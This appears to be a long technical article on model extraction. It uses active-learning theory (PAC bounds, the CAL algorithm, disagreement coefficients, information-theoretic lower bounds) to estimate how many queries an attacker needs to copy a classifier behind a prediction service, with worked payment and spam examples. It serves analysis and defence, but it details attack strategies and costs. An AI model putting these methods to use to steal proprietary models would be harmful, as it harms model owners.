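# How many queries it takes to steal a classifier: label complexity bounds from active learning

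## The setting: learning a classifier from its answers to queries

Model extraction means copying a machine-learning model that one can use but not look inside. The usual target is a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into a fixed set of categories (spam or legitimate mail, fraudulent or ordinary payments). Its owner has trained it at some expense and put it behind a query interface, where customers send inputs and get labels back, often for a small fee per query. An attacker also sends inputs, records all the labels, and trains a model on them. With enough queries, or well-chosen ones, the attacker's model gives much the same answers as the original, called the victim in the literature. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, credits Tramèr and colleagues with the first such attacks, in 2016, against online services that ran logistic regressions, decision trees and neural networks.

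Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, distinguish two motives for copying a model. A thief wants a working model without paying for the data and the training. An attacker on reconnaissance wants a copy to help find inputs that fool the original model or check whether a given person's record was in that model's training data. In both cases, as the survey *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) stresses, the copy is on the attacker's own machine, outside the original service's access controls and usage limits.

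The attacker's main obstacle is the number of queries needed to copy the classifier. Each query costs money and gives the provider a chance to notice something odd, so it matters whether a particular classifier takes a hundred queries or a hundred million. The price per query can be low: Amazon charged $0.0001 per online prediction in 2019, or $100 for a million. The theory of active learning concerns almost the same number. In active learning, a learner starts with unlabelled inputs and chooses which of them to have labelled. The theory bounds how many labels the learner needs to reach a given error.

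### The extraction experiment

*Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction* (Chandrasekaran, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2019) uses the resemblance between the two to define model extraction as an experiment. The hypothesis class F is a publicly known set of candidate models, such as all linear classifiers over 64 features. The server holds a secret member of this class, f\*. The attacker sends an input x, receives f\*(x), and uses all the answers so far to choose the next input. After at most q queries, the attacker outputs a copy. The attack succeeds if the copy's error against f\* is at most ε, where the error function and ε are fixed before the experiment begins.

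An attack can succeed once by luck, so the definition requires a minimum probability of success. An ε-extraction attack of complexity q and confidence γ must succeed with probability at least γ for every member of F the server might hold, where the probability is over the attacker's random choices.

This set-up matches a variant of active learning called query synthesis (or learning with membership queries), in which the learner may ask for the label of any input it can write down, natural or not. Suppose such a learner has label complexity q(ε, δ), meaning that q(ε, δ) labels suffice for it to reach error ε with probability at least 1 − δ, whatever the target in F. Then, as Chandrasekaran and colleagues observe, there is an ε-extraction attack with q(ε, δ) queries and confidence 1 − δ. The attacker runs the learner, forwards each of its label requests to the server, and returns the resulting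 model. The learner's guarantee carries over to the attack because it doesn't depend on who supplies the labels.

Conversely, an attacker who succeeds against every f\* in F with q queries is a query-synthesis learner for F. A good learning algorithm is therefore an attack, and a lower bound on the number of labels a learner needs is also a lower bound on the number of queries such an attacker needs.

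The error function in this definition may not be the quantity a provider cares about. For linear classifiers, the work on query synthesis often uses the geometric error, which is the length of the difference between the unit vectors perpendicular to the two classifiers' boundaries. If inputs are spread evenly in all directions, a small geometric error ε means that the classifiers disagree on about ε/π of the inputs. But if nearly all real inputs fall in the thin wedge between the two boundaries, the classifiers disagree on nearly all of them, with the same geometric error. Wang and Dughmi (2026) make the general point in *On the Sample Complexity of Active Learning with Membership Queries*: without samples from the input distribution or some prior knowledge of it, a learner can guarantee nothing about its error there, since the distribution may put all its weight on inputs whose labels the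 queries did not determine. An attacker therefore needs some knowledge of the victim's real traffic to guarantee a match on it.

### Fidelity and accuracy

The quality of a copied classifier can mean its accuracy or its fidelity. Accuracy is agreement with the true labels, and fidelity is the share of inputs, under a stated distribution, on which the copy gives the same answer as the victim.

Suppose a spam filter, the victim, classifies 900 of 1,000 emails correctly. A copy that reproduces all of its answers, including the mistakes, has 100% fidelity and 90% accuracy. A model that classifies all 1,000 emails correctly has 100% accuracy but only 90% fidelity, because it disagrees with the victim on the 100 emails the victim gets wrong. A third model might also make 100 mistakes, but on different emails. It has the same 90% accuracy as the victim but disagrees with it on 200 emails, so its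 fidelity is 80%. In this example, a copy that matches the victim's accuracy can therefore have fidelity anywhere from 80% to 100%.

Fidelity constrains accuracy more tightly than the reverse. If a copy disagrees with the victim on a share τ of inputs, its overall accuracy can differ from the victim's by at most τ. An attacker who reaches 99% fidelity to a filter with 90% accuracy therefore has a filter with at least 89% accuracy. A bound on the queries needed for fidelity thus also covers the thief, who only wants accuracy, although it may overstate how many queries the thief needs, because matching the victim's mistakes takes extra queries.

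Fidelity is defined relative to a stated distribution of inputs. Jagielski and colleagues note that an attacker looking for inputs that fool the victim cares about slightly perturbed inputs, where fidelity may be quite different than on ordinary ones. Their strictest goal is functionally equivalent extraction, in which the copy agrees with the victim on every possible input. This is much harder than reaching 99% or even 99.99% fidelity on natural data.

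Using the victim's answers as the labels, in place of the true ones, simplifies the learning theory. "Error" then means disagreement with the victim, so the labels are always correct, even if the victim misclassifies a tenth of its inputs.

### What random queries cost

The baseline for any estimate is an attacker who sends inputs drawn at random from the distribution of interest. Learning theorists call this passive learning, and the standard framework for it is PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning. Given ε and δ, the learner must, with probability at least 1 − δ, output a model whose error exceeds that of the best model in the class by at most ε. Zhu (2023), in *Interactive Machine Learning*, calls this difference the excess error.

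How many random labels this takes depends on how rich the class is, which is usually measured by its VC dimension, d. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. Threshold classifiers on a line, which output 0 below some point and 1 from there on, can give a single input either label. They can never label the left of two inputs 1 and the right one 0, so d = 1. Intervals on a line (1 inside, 0 outside) can produce all four labellings of two inputs but cannot label three inputs 1, 0, 1 from left to right, so d = 2. Linear classifiers through the origin over 64 features have d = 64.

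If the victim belongs to the attacker's class, theorists speak of the realizable case. Some model in the class then agrees with the victim everywhere, and excess error is the same thing as disagreement. The number of random labels needed is of order

(d + log(1/δ)) / ε,

or d/ε for short. *Revisiting Agnostic PAC Learning* (2024) credits Hanneke, building on work by Simon, with the first algorithm to reach it. Learners that must output a member of the class pay an extra factor of up to log(1/ε) on the first term. An attacker need not, because nothing obliges a stolen copy to belong to any particular class; the attacker can split the answers into three parts, fit one model to each part without error, and let the three vote, which is enough to avoid the logarithm. For the linear classifier with d = 64 and a target of 99% fidelity, d/ε is 6,400 queries.

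Often the victim is not in the attacker's class. The provider may run a deep network while the attacker fits a simpler model or a network of the wrong design. This is the misspecified case, usually called "agnostic" in the literature. The best-in-class disagreement ν is the lowest disagreement with the victim that any model in the attacker's class reaches. No number of queries can get a copy from the class below ν, so an attacker who wants total disagreement τ needs excess error ε = τ − ν.

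Mathiasen, Qian and Zhivotovskiy (2026), in *An Optimal Agnostic PAC Algorithm*, settled the cost of passive learning here up to constant factors. With n random labels, their learner's excess error is at most a constant times

√(νD/n) + D/n, where D = d + log(1/δ).

The number of labels follows from requiring each term to be at most about ε. This means n must be of order νD/ε² for the square-root term and D/ε for the other, which add up to D(ν + ε)/ε². Dropping the confidence term leaves d(ν + ε)/ε². This equals d/ε when ν = 0, and misspecification multiplies that by 1 + ν/ε. In the running example, suppose the best linear model disagrees with the victim on 5% of inputs and the attacker wants to come within one percentage point of that. The number of labels rises from 6,400 to 38,400, and the resulting copy has only 94% fidelity.

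In their discussion of defences, Chandrasekaran and colleagues quote the same expression, up to logarithmic factors, but use ν for the victim's own generalization error. A victim with 10% error on its task can still have ν = 0 for an attacker whose hypothesis class contains it, so anyone checking an estimate needs to know which ν it uses.

The two formulas are useful for showing how the number of queries scales, not for predicting the number itself. Doubling d doubles the number of queries. Halving ε doubles it when ν is small relative to ε and quadruples it when ν is large. The constant in the theorem of Mathiasen and colleagues is 2·10⁸, which, taken literally, would make extraction infeasible for everyone. But that constant comes from the proof technique, and real learners need far fewer queries.

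A matching lower bound exists, but it shows only that *some* class of VC dimension d is this hard to learn under *some* distribution. A victim also always gives the same input the same label, while the general theory allows labels that are partly random. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning* (2026) examines whether a given class is any easier to learn under that restriction.

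### What choosing the queries can save

An active learner chooses which inputs to have labelled. In pool-based learning, it may query only inputs from a pool of unlabelled examples drawn from the data distribution. In query synthesis, it may query any input, which makes it far more powerful for some classes. Chandrasekaran and colleagues regard query synthesis as the right model for an attacker who knows nothing about the data distribution. Synthesized inputs are awkward for a human to label, but a prediction service will label even noise.

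Dasgupta's *Coarse sample complexity bounds for active learning* opens with the example of a threshold classifier. Suppose the attacker wants a copy that disagrees with the victim on at most 0.1% of inputs, so ε = 0.001. If the attacker queries random inputs, nearly all the labels are wasted, because the attacker could already infer the labels of inputs far from the victim's threshold from other answers. The informative inputs lie near the threshold, in a region with probability about 0.001, so it takes around 1/ε = 1,000 random draws to hit one.

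Now suppose the attacker collects the same 1,000 inputs without labels and sorts them. The victim's answers along the sorted list must be a run of 0s followed by a run of 1s, so there are 1,001 possible places for the switch. The attacker queries the middle input. If the answer is 1, the switch is at or to the left of that input, and if it is 0, the switch is to the right. Either answer rules out about half the possibilities. Ten such queries can distinguish 2¹⁰ = 1,024 cases, which is enough to locate the switch and so learn the labels of all 1,000 inputs.

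High confidence requires a little more data. Every threshold consistent with the answers is within 0.1% of the victim's if at least one input falls within that distance on each side of the victim's threshold. By a union bound, ln(40)/0.001, or about 3,700, draws are enough to make this at least 95% likely. The passive attacker needs labels for all of them, while the active attacker needs only 12 queries. Reducing the error from 0.1% to 0.01% multiplies the passive attacker's queries by ten and adds three or four to the active attacker's. Theorists call these savings exponential because the label complexity of active learning here grows with log(1/ε), while that of passive learning grows with 1/ε.

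These savings depend on the class and even on the particular victim. Dasgupta shows that for linear classifiers in the plane, with inputs on a circle, some victims require about 1/ε labels under any pool-based strategy. The ten queries also relied on 1,000 unlabelled inputs, which the count leaves out and which an attacker may not be able to get easily. *Beyond Labeling Oracles* (2023) argues that the low query counts in the extraction literature are mostly due to data the attackers already held, and points out that active-learning research reports smaller savings in comparable settings. A provider whose inputs are private, such as medical scans or internal transactions, therefore has some protection that a count of labels doesn't measure. A provider of a general image classifier has very little, since suitable images are publicly available. Jagielski and colleagues drew on a public dataset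 of 1.3 million images as unlabelled material for attacking a model trained on a billion private ones.

### From a bound to an estimate

Estimating the cost for a particular classifier comes down to a sequence of choices and corrections:

1. Fix the target: the distribution on which the copy should match the victim, and the disagreement τ the attacker will tolerate there.
2. Pick the attacker's class, find its VC dimension, and compute the label complexity as if the victim belonged to the class. Here the estimate needs a measure of how fast well-chosen queries narrow down the candidates for this victim.
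3. Adjust for the inputs the attacker can send, whether a pool of natural ones or anything at all.
4. Adjust for misspecification, by estimating ν and splitting τ into ν and ε.
5. Adjust for what the answers contain, since confidence scores make the attacker's job easier and deliberate errors make it harder.
6. Compare the result with what measured attacks have cost.

Most of the resulting numbers are upper bounds on the queries an attacker needs. An upper bound of 900 means that some attack can steal the classifier with at most 900 queries. A bound of 900 million applies to one method of attack, and an attacker with a better-suited class or a smarter way of choosing inputs might need only 900. For reassurance, the provider needs a lower bound, which is a proof that no attacker within the stated rules can succeed with fewer queries.

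A network can take a huge number of queries to extract exactly and still be easy to copy approximately. Jagielski and colleagues prove that some two-layer networks of width 3k take on the order of pᵏ queries to extract exactly, where p is the number of values an input feature can take. For 8-bit pixels and k = 10, that is about 10²⁴ queries. The networks in the proof are hard to extract because they return zero everywhere except on a fraction p⁻ᵏ of the input space, and the attacker needs the queries to find that fraction. If inputs are spread evenly over the space, a copy that always returns zero agrees with such a network on all but about one input in 10²⁴, and the attacker can write it down without sending any queries.

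## When the attacker's model class contains the victim: learning by disagreement

Binary search works on a threshold classifier because the attacker can sort the inputs and query the middle one. Most classes have no such ordering, so a general estimate needs a strategy that works for any class. *Improving Generalization with Active Learning* (Cohn, Atlas and Ladner, 1994) introduced the standard one, called CAL after its inventors. CAL queries an input's label unless earlier answers already determine it. It assumes the realizable case, in which the victim f\* belongs to the attacker's hypothesis class F.

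### The algorithm

The attacker keeps track of the version space V, the set of models in F that agree with every answer received so far. At the start V is the whole of F. The attacker then repeats the following steps:

1. Draw an input x, without a label, from the distribution on which the copy should match the victim.
2. Check whether any two models in V give x different labels. The inputs for which this is true make up the disagreement region, DIS(V).
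3. If all models in V agree on x, skip it.
4. If two of them differ, query x and remove from V every model that contradicts the answer.

Any model left in V at the end can serve as the copy.

Skipping an input loses no information. The victim always stays in V because it agrees with all of its own answers. So if all models in V agree on x, they agree on the victim's label, and a query would have removed none of them. After m inputs, V is therefore exactly the set the attacker would have reached by querying all m. Wiener, Hanneke and El-Yaniv (2014) build their analysis on this fact in *A Compression Technique for Analyzing Disagreement-Based Active Learning*. Anything known about passive learning from m labelled inputs also holds for CAL after m inputs, although CAL has requested fewer labels.

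As a small example, suppose a payment service gives each payment a risk score, uniform between 0 and 1, and flags every payment with a score of 0.62 or more. The attacker knows that the classifier is a threshold on the score but not where the threshold lies. Ten payments come up in random order:

| Score | Thresholds still possible | Query? | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 0 to 1 | yes | 0 |
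| 0.81 | 0.35 to 1 | yes | 1 |
| 0.17 | 0.35 to 0.81 | no | |
| 0.58 | 0.35 to 0.81 | yes | 0 |
| 0.92 | 0.58 to 0.81 | no | |
| 0.66 | 0.58 to 0.81 | yes | 1 |
| 0.44 | 0.58 to 0.66 | no | |
| 0.73 | 0.58 to 0.66 | no | |
| 0.60 | 0.58 to 0.66 | yes | 0 |
| 0.05 | 0.60 to 0.66 | no | |

Five queries give the attacker all ten labels and place the threshold between 0.60 and 0.66.

Queries become rarer as the run goes on. The attacker queries a new input only if it lies closer to the victim's threshold than every earlier input on the same side. Each of m random inputs is equally likely to be the closest, so the chance of querying the m-th input is at most 1/m per side, or 2/m in total. Over the 3,700 inputs of the earlier threshold example, this adds up to about 16 queries on average, compared with 12 for binary search.

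CAL needs slightly more queries than binary search because it takes inputs as they come and queries any whose label is in doubt, even if the answer will rule out very few models. Hanneke (2011) notes in *Activized Learning* that such methods are sometimes called "mellow" and describes them as the least one can expect from a reasonable active learner. A bound on CAL's queries therefore bounds the number a fairly unsophisticated attacker needs.

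### The disagreement coefficient

In the threshold example, the disagreement region shrinks in proportion to the error of the surviving models. For some other classes it shrinks more slowly, so CAL saves few queries. The disagreement coefficient θ measures how large the region can be relative to that error.

For a radius r, let B(f\*, r) be the set of models in F that disagree with the victim on at most a share r of inputs. Its disagreement region, DIS(B(f\*, r)), contains every input on which at least two of these models differ. For a floor r₀, the coefficient is

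θ(r₀) = the supremum, over all r > r₀, of Pr[DIS(B(f\*, r))] / r,

or 1 if that is larger. Each model in the ball is wrong about at most a share r of inputs, but different models can be wrong about different inputs. θ is the largest factor by which their combined disagreement exceeds r. An attacker who wants error ε can set the floor at r₀ = ε, because finer differences between models don't matter at that target.

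For the payment service, the ball of radius 0.05 contains the thresholds from 0.57 to 0.67. These thresholds disagree on scores between 0.57 and 0.67, which have probability 0.10, so the ratio is 0.10/0.05 = 2. It is also 2 at every smaller radius.

A blocklist behaves very differently. Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely accounts, the victim blocks none of them, and F contains the victim and 1,000 other models that each block a different account. Each of those models disagrees with the victim on only 0.1% of inputs, but for every account, one of them disagrees with the victim. The ratio at r = 0.001 is therefore 1,000, and CAL has to query every account it hasn't already queried.

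Since a probability is at most 1, θ(r₀) cannot exceed 1/r₀, and the blocklist reaches that maximum. The coefficient depends on the class, the input distribution and the victim, so calculating it for a real model requires a separate analysis.

### Deriving the bound

The derivation starts by bounding how often a surviving model can disagree with the victim after m inputs. Suppose first that F is finite. A model that disagrees with the victim on more than a share r of inputs survives m random inputs with probability at most (1 − r)ᵐ, which is at most e⁻ʳᵐ. There are at most |F| such models, so the probability that any survives is at most |F|·e⁻ʳᵐ. Setting this bound equal to δ gives r = ln(|F|/δ)/m.

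For infinite classes the VC dimension d takes over the role of ln|F|, at the price of a logarithm. By a classical result that Hanneke (2015), in *Refined Error Bounds for Several Learning Algorithms*, restates, with probability at least 1 − δ every surviving model disagrees with the victim on at most a constant times

rₘ = (d·log(m/d) + log(1/δ)) / m

of the inputs. Up to that constant, the whole version space therefore lies inside the ball B(f\*, rₘ), and its disagreement region lies inside the ball's. By the definition of θ, that region has probability at most θ·rₘ. This is also a limit on the chance that the next input triggers a query.

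The expected number of queries is the sum of these chances over all the inputs drawn. It helps to group the inputs into batches of doubling size. The batch from the 2,000th input to the 4,000th has twice as many inputs as the one from the 1,000th to the 2,000th, but each input is about half as likely to trigger a query. Every batch therefore costs roughly θ·d queries times a logarithm. The attacker can stop once rₘ has fallen to ε, which happens after about (d/ε)·log(1/ε) inputs. Beyond the first d inputs, that is about log(1/ε) doublings, so the total is of order

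θ·d·log²(1/ε).

One of the two logarithms is avoidable. Giné and Koltchinskii showed that log θ can replace log(m/d) in the limit on the surviving models' error. With that improvement, as Wiener and colleagues state it, the number of queries CAL needs to reach error ε with probability at least 1 − δ is at most a constant times

θ·(d·ln(eθ) + ln(log₂(1/ε)/δ))·log₂(1/ε), where θ = θ(ε).

The confidence level has little effect on the total here. With d = 64, θ = 10 and ε = 0.01, requiring 99.9% confidence instead of 95% raises the total by less than 2%.

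For a finite class, *The Cost of Replicability in Active Learning* quotes a similar bound of log(1/ε)·θ·log(|F|·log(1/ε)/δ) from Hsu's 2010 thesis. The corresponding bound for passive learning is (1/ε)·log(|F|/δ).

*The Cost of Replicability in Active Learning* (2024) notes that the improvement in ε is exponential if θ stays finite. The bound for finite classes is useful when the VC dimension is unknown, since a model stored in b bits belongs to a class of at most 2ᵇ models, for which ln|F| is at most about 0.69b. For 64 weights of 8 bits each, ln|F| is at most about 355.

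### How much CAL saves

CAL replaces the factor 1/ε in the passive query count d/ε with roughly θ·log θ·log(1/ε), so the number of queries saved depends on how θ compares with 1/ε. The table uses the linear classifier with d = 64, 95% confidence and a made-up coefficient of θ = 10, and sets all unknown constants to 1. The last column shows how many unlabelled inputs the attacker must draw.

| Target disagreement ε | Random queries, d/ε | CAL queries | Unlabelled inputs for CAL |
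|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6,400 | 14,400 | 29,800 |
| 0.1% | 64,000 | 21,600 | 445,000 |
| 0.01% | 640,000 | 28,800 | 5.9 million |

At 99% fidelity, the formula for CAL gives more queries than the one for random querying, so CAL doesn't guarantee the attacker any reduction. At 99.99%, CAL needs about a twentieth as many queries as random querying. Raising the target from 99% to 99.99% multiplies the number of queries by 100 for random querying but only doubles it for CAL. These figures set the constants to 1, so they show how the query counts scale but don't predict the counts in a real attack.

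Wiener and colleagues also prove a converse. If passive learning needs at least order 1/ε labels, as it usually does, CAL's label complexity is a power of log(1/ε) exactly when θ(r₀) is a power of log(1/r₀). So if a provider finds that θ grows faster than any power of log(1/r₀) as r₀ falls, CAL will not give exponential savings. A different strategy still might, because disagreement-based methods are sometimes suboptimal, as Hanneke notes.

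The bound can also overstate the number of queries CAL needs by a factor of up to about d. Wiener and colleagues give the example of a victim that outputs 1 on k separate, evenly spaced intervals of a line. For k = 10, the VC dimension is 20 and θ is around 40, so θ·d is 800. But only 40 answers matter, those for the inputs just either side of the 20 endpoints. They get a tighter bound by counting the smallest set of answers that would leave the same version space. In the payment example, this set contains two answers, at 0.60 and 0.66. CAL always makes at least as many queries as there are answers in this set, and the number it needs is at most the largest size the set reaches during learning, multiplied by logarithmic factors.

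A provider may not need the formula. It has both the victim and the traffic, so where CAL is feasible, it can run CAL against its own model and count the queries.

### Unlabelled inputs

With CAL, the attacker needs fewer labels but still has to draw as many inputs as a passive learner that picks any consistent model. For linear classifiers through the origin over n features, *When Can Unlabeled Data Pools Replace Membership Queries?* (2026) gives this number of inputs as order (n·log(1/ε) + log(1/δ))/ε. The table's last column uses this formula.

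Cohn and colleagues had problems like speech recognition in mind, where recordings are plentiful but laborious to label. For a model thief, labels may be easier to get than inputs. At $0.0001 per query, labels for 640,000 inputs cost $64, while 5.9 million realistic inputs could be much harder to get. The attacker might then prefer to query at random. CAL makes more sense when the provider limits the number of queries or watches for unusual volumes, because the attacker filters inputs on their own machine and the provider sees only those that pass.

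### A certificate for the copy

In the realizable case, the attacker can also bound the copy's error. The victim and the copy are both in V, so any input on which they differ lies in the disagreement region. The copy's error is therefore at most the probability of that region, as Cohn and colleagues point out. In the payment example, the region runs from 0.60 to 0.66, so no surviving threshold disagrees with the victim on more than 6% of payments.

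The attacker can measure the disagreement region without querying the victim. After the last query, the attacker draws 300 fresh inputs and checks whether the surviving models agree on all of them. If the region had a probability of 1% or more, all 300 inputs would miss it with probability at most 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. A passive attacker who wants similar assurance has to set aside some labelled inputs for testing.

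The certificate is conservative, though. A copy with its threshold at 0.63 would disagree with the victim on 1% of payments, but the certificate only guarantees at most 6%. In some cases, getting a certificate takes far more queries than getting a good copy. *Algorithms for Active Learning* (Hsu, 2010) gives the example of a classifier that outputs 1 inside an interval and 0 elsewhere. If the victim outputs 0 on every input in the pool, an attacker who guesses "always 0" is right from the start, but must query every input to rule out a tiny interval around one of them.

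Hanneke describes a general result of this kind by Balcan, Hanneke and Vaughan. If learners must detect when they have reached the target accuracy, there are victims and distributions on which no active learner beats passive learning. Without that requirement, for any class of finite VC dimension, any fixed distribution and any given passive learner, some active learner eventually does better on every nontrivial target. A thief doesn't need proof that the copy is good, so a large number of queries needed only for verification is no reason for a provider to feel safe.

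### The fewest queries any attacker could need

The bounds so far show how many queries are enough for an attacker. A lower bound comes from counting the information in the answers. Each yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit, so q answers can distinguish at most 2^q cases.

The number of cases the attacker must distinguish depends on the covering number N(r). This is the smallest number of models in F such that every model in F is within disagreement r of at least one of them. Kulkarni, Mitter and Tsitsiklis (1990), in *Active Learning Using Arbitrary Binary Valued Queries*, prove that a learner needs at least

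log₂((1 − δ)·N(2ε))

queries to get within ε of every possible target with probability at least 1 − δ.

If covering F takes N(2ε) balls of radius 2ε, then F contains N(2ε) models that are pairwise at least 2ε apart. A copy can be within ε of only one of them. A deterministic attacker can end up with at most 2^q different copies after q answers, and so can succeed against at most 2^q of these models. If the victim is equally likely to be any of them, the chance of success is at most 2^q/N(2ε), and this bound also holds for an attacker who makes random choices. To succeed with probability at least 1 − δ against every victim, an attacker must therefore have 2^q ≥ (1 − δ)·N(2ε).

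For thresholds with uniform inputs and ε = 0.001, each ball of radius 0.002 covers an interval of length 0.004, so N(2ε) is about 250. At 95% confidence, the attacker needs at least 8 queries. Binary search uses 12, which is close to the best possible.

For the linear classifier over 64 features, if inputs are spread evenly in all directions, two classifiers disagree on a share of inputs equal to the angle between their boundaries divided by 180°. For ε = 0.01, a ball of radius 2ε contains all classifiers within 3.6° of its centre, which is about 2⁻²⁵⁶ of all possible directions. Covering every direction takes at least about 2²⁵⁶ balls, so no attacker can guarantee 99% fidelity with 95% confidence in fewer than about 256 queries. For 99.99% fidelity, the minimum is about 675.

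This lower bound holds for any method of choosing queries, including synthesized inputs, and for copies outside F. It barely depends on δ, since accepting a 50% chance of failure lowers it by only one query. The bound rests on two assumptions. The first is that the attacker must be prepared for every victim in F, so one who already knows roughly what the victim looks like may need fewer queries. The second is that each answer is one of two labels. With ten categories, an answer can carry up to 3.3 bits and the minimum falls by that factor; confidence scores can carry far more.

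The bound may also be far below the number of queries any real attacker needs. Kulkarni and colleagues allow arbitrary yes-or-no questions about the target, such as whether it belongs to a given half of the class. The attacker can then halve the candidates every time, so log₂ N(ε) questions are enough. A prediction service only returns the label of a given input, and for some classes no input splits the candidates evenly. On the blocklist, ten arbitrary questions would be enough to pick out the target from 1,001 candidates, but a query about an account that isn't blocked eliminates only one of them.

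### What it takes to run CAL

CAL as stated requires the attacker to know, for every input, whether any two models in the version space disagree on it. Storing the version space is infeasible for most classes. Cohn and colleagues found the disagreement region awkward to represent exactly even for rectangles in the plane, because negative examples near the corners cut notches into it.

*A general agnostic active learning algorithm* (Dasgupta, Hsu and Monteleoni, 2007) avoids this problem by recasting CAL as ordinary supervised learning. The attacker adds x with the label 0 to the answers so far and looks for a model in F that fits everything, then repeats the search with the label 1. If both searches succeed, x is in the disagreement region and worth querying. If only one succeeds, its label is the victim's. Hsu shows that this form of CAL is efficient whenever the corresponding passive learning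 problem is. For linear classifiers, each search is a linear program, which a computer solves quickly. An attacker who keeps one consistent model already has a fit for one of the two labels, so checking 29,800 unlabelled inputs takes about 29,800 linear programs.

CAL is harder to use with neural networks. Finding a network that fits a set of labels exactly is intractable in general, and training can fail to find one even when it exists. An attacker could then wrongly conclude that a label is settled and skip an informative input. Large networks are also often flexible enough to fit either label on a new input while still matching all the earlier answers, in which case the disagreement region hardly shrinks and CAL queries almost everything.

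The obvious shortcut, training a single network and querying inputs on which its output is undecided (say, between 0.1 and 0.9), can miss part of the target. That output measures only one network's uncertainty, whereas CAL queries inputs on which different consistent networks disagree. In an example from Cohn and colleagues, the target consists of two separate regions, and the initial random sample happens to contain no positive examples from one of them. The trained network confidently classifies that region as negative, so the method never queries it and still hasn't found it after ten rounds.

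Cohn and colleagues approximate the disagreement region by training two networks on the same answers, pushing one to label as much of the input space positive as it can and the other to label as little positive as it can. The attacker then queries inputs on which the two differ. If the approximation is too large, the attacker wastes queries, and if it is too small, the attacker must take care to cover the missed parts in later rounds. Cohn and colleagues also suggest querying in batches, since recomputing the region after every answer brings diminishing returns.

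Later work avoids version spaces. Zhu gives efficient active learners that rely on a standard regression routine, and extends the approach to neural networks. The exponential savings come from letting the model abstain on uncertain inputs for a controlled penalty. So for most practical attacks on neural networks, the CAL bound describes an idealized attacker with unlimited computing power, while a real attacker uses an approximation that lacks the same guarantee.

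## Working out the disagreement coefficient for a given victim

Within a single class, the disagreement coefficient θ can be 4 for one victim and 10,000 for another.

One way to compute it is through flipping costs. For an input x, look for the model in F that labels x differently from the victim and otherwise disagrees with the victim as little as possible. The share of inputs on which that model and the victim disagree is the cost of flipping x. If two models in the ball of radius r give x different labels, one of them must differ from the victim there, so the ball's disagreement region consists of the inputs that cost at most r to flip. A provider can therefore estimate θ as follows:

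1. Sample inputs from the traffic and compute the flipping cost of each.
2. For each radius r above ε, divide the share of inputs that cost at most r by r.
3. Take the largest ratio, or 1 if that is larger.

### Thresholds and intervals

The smallest change to a threshold classifier that flips a given input is to move the threshold just past it, which also flips every input in between. On each side of the threshold, at most a share r of all inputs can be flipped by a move that changes a share r or less of the labels. The two sides together make up at most 2r, so θ is at most 2 for thresholds, whatever the input distribution, and the payment example reaches this maximum.

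Now take a service that flags payments whose amount lies between two limits, and let w be the share of payments it flags. One way to flip an unflagged payment is to stretch the interval until it covers the payment. Another is to drop the interval altogether, at a cost of w, and put a tiny new one around the payment. No payment therefore costs much more than w to flip. For r below w, each of the two limits can move in or out by up to r, which puts at most 4r of the inputs within reach. Once r exceeds w, every input is within reach, and the ratio jumps to about 1/w. This gives the value that Hanneke (2011), in *Rates of Convergence in Active Learning*, states for uniform inputs:

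θ = max(1/w, 4).

A filter that flags 30% of payments has θ = 4, and one that flags 1% has θ = 100. If the interval is empty or narrower than ε, then θ(ε) = 1/ε, the largest possible value. This doesn't protect the provider, because an attacker can then meet the target without sending any queries by answering 0 to everything.

Even for wider intervals, multiplying by θ overestimates the number of queries. Hanneke analyzes CAL on this example in *Activized Learning*. CAL has to query every input until it finds the first flagged payment, which takes about 1/w queries. This search happens only once. After that, CAL has two threshold problems to solve, one at each limit, and its queries quickly become rare. With w = 1% and ε = 0.01%, the search takes about 100 queries on average and the two limits take roughly 25 more, whereas the formula θ·d·ln(1/ε) gives about 1,800.

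The coefficient also depends on how much spare capacity the attacker's class has. If the class allows two intervals but the victim uses only one, a classifier in the class can flag any one unflagged input with the spare interval, or unflag any one flagged input by splitting the victim's interval around it, and still agree with the victim almost everywhere else. So θ(ε) is 1/ε, however wide the victim's interval is. At ε = 0.01%, a filter that flags 30% of payments has θ = 4 in the class of single intervals and θ = 10,000 in the class of two intervals. Hanneke finds the same for unions of any number of intervals, whenever the victim needs fewer than the class allows.

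A provider who computes θ for a richer class than necessary will overestimate how many queries the attack needs. Using the smallest class that contains the victim is safer, since an attacker might guess that class or try small classes first.

### Linear classifiers

For linear classifiers through the origin, the standard calculation assumes that inputs are spread evenly over the surface of a sphere. An input's label flips only if the boundary of the attacker's model is tilted past it. A tilt of 1.8° changes the labels of 1% of inputs, so any input within 1.8° of the boundary can be flipped by a tilt that changes at most 1% of labels.

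On a sphere of radius 1, tilting the victim's boundary by 1.8° can change the labels of inputs up to 0.031 away from it. In two dimensions, only 2% of inputs are that close. In 64 dimensions, about 20% are, because most of a high-dimensional sphere lies near any given plane through its centre. An input's distance from the boundary is typically about 1/√d, which is 0.125 in 64 dimensions. Each model tilted by 1.8° disagrees with the victim on only 1% of inputs, but models can tilt in many directions, and together their regions of disagreement cover about 20% of inputs.

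The ratio is therefore about 20 for d = 64, and it grows with √d. Hanneke gives the range for d > 2 as

(π/4)·√d ≤ θ ≤ π·√d,

which is 6.3 to 25 for d = 64. Constants matter here. Lecture slides from Columbia University list the coefficient as at most √d, which would be 8. Anyone who plugs 8 into the bound gets less than half the query count that the calculated value of 20 gives.

The table uses the upper end, θ = 25. The third column gives the simplified bound θ·d·ln(1/ε), with constants dropped. The last column adds back the log θ and confidence terms from Wiener and colleagues' bound, at 95% confidence.

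| Target disagreement ε | Random queries, d/ε | θ·d·ln(1/ε) | Fuller CAL bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6,400 | 7,400 | 46,000 |
| 0.1% | 64,000 | 11,100 | 69,000 |
| 0.01% | 640,000 | 14,800 | 92,000 |

As with the made-up θ = 10 in the previous section, CAL's bounds show no savings over random queries at 99% fidelity. At 99.99%, the simplified bound is about 43 times lower than the figure for random queries, and the fuller bound is 7 times lower. The simplified bound breaks even at about 99.2% fidelity and the fuller one at about 99.9%. For a rough copy of a linear model, a provider can reasonably use the random-query figure as the number of queries a simple attack needs.

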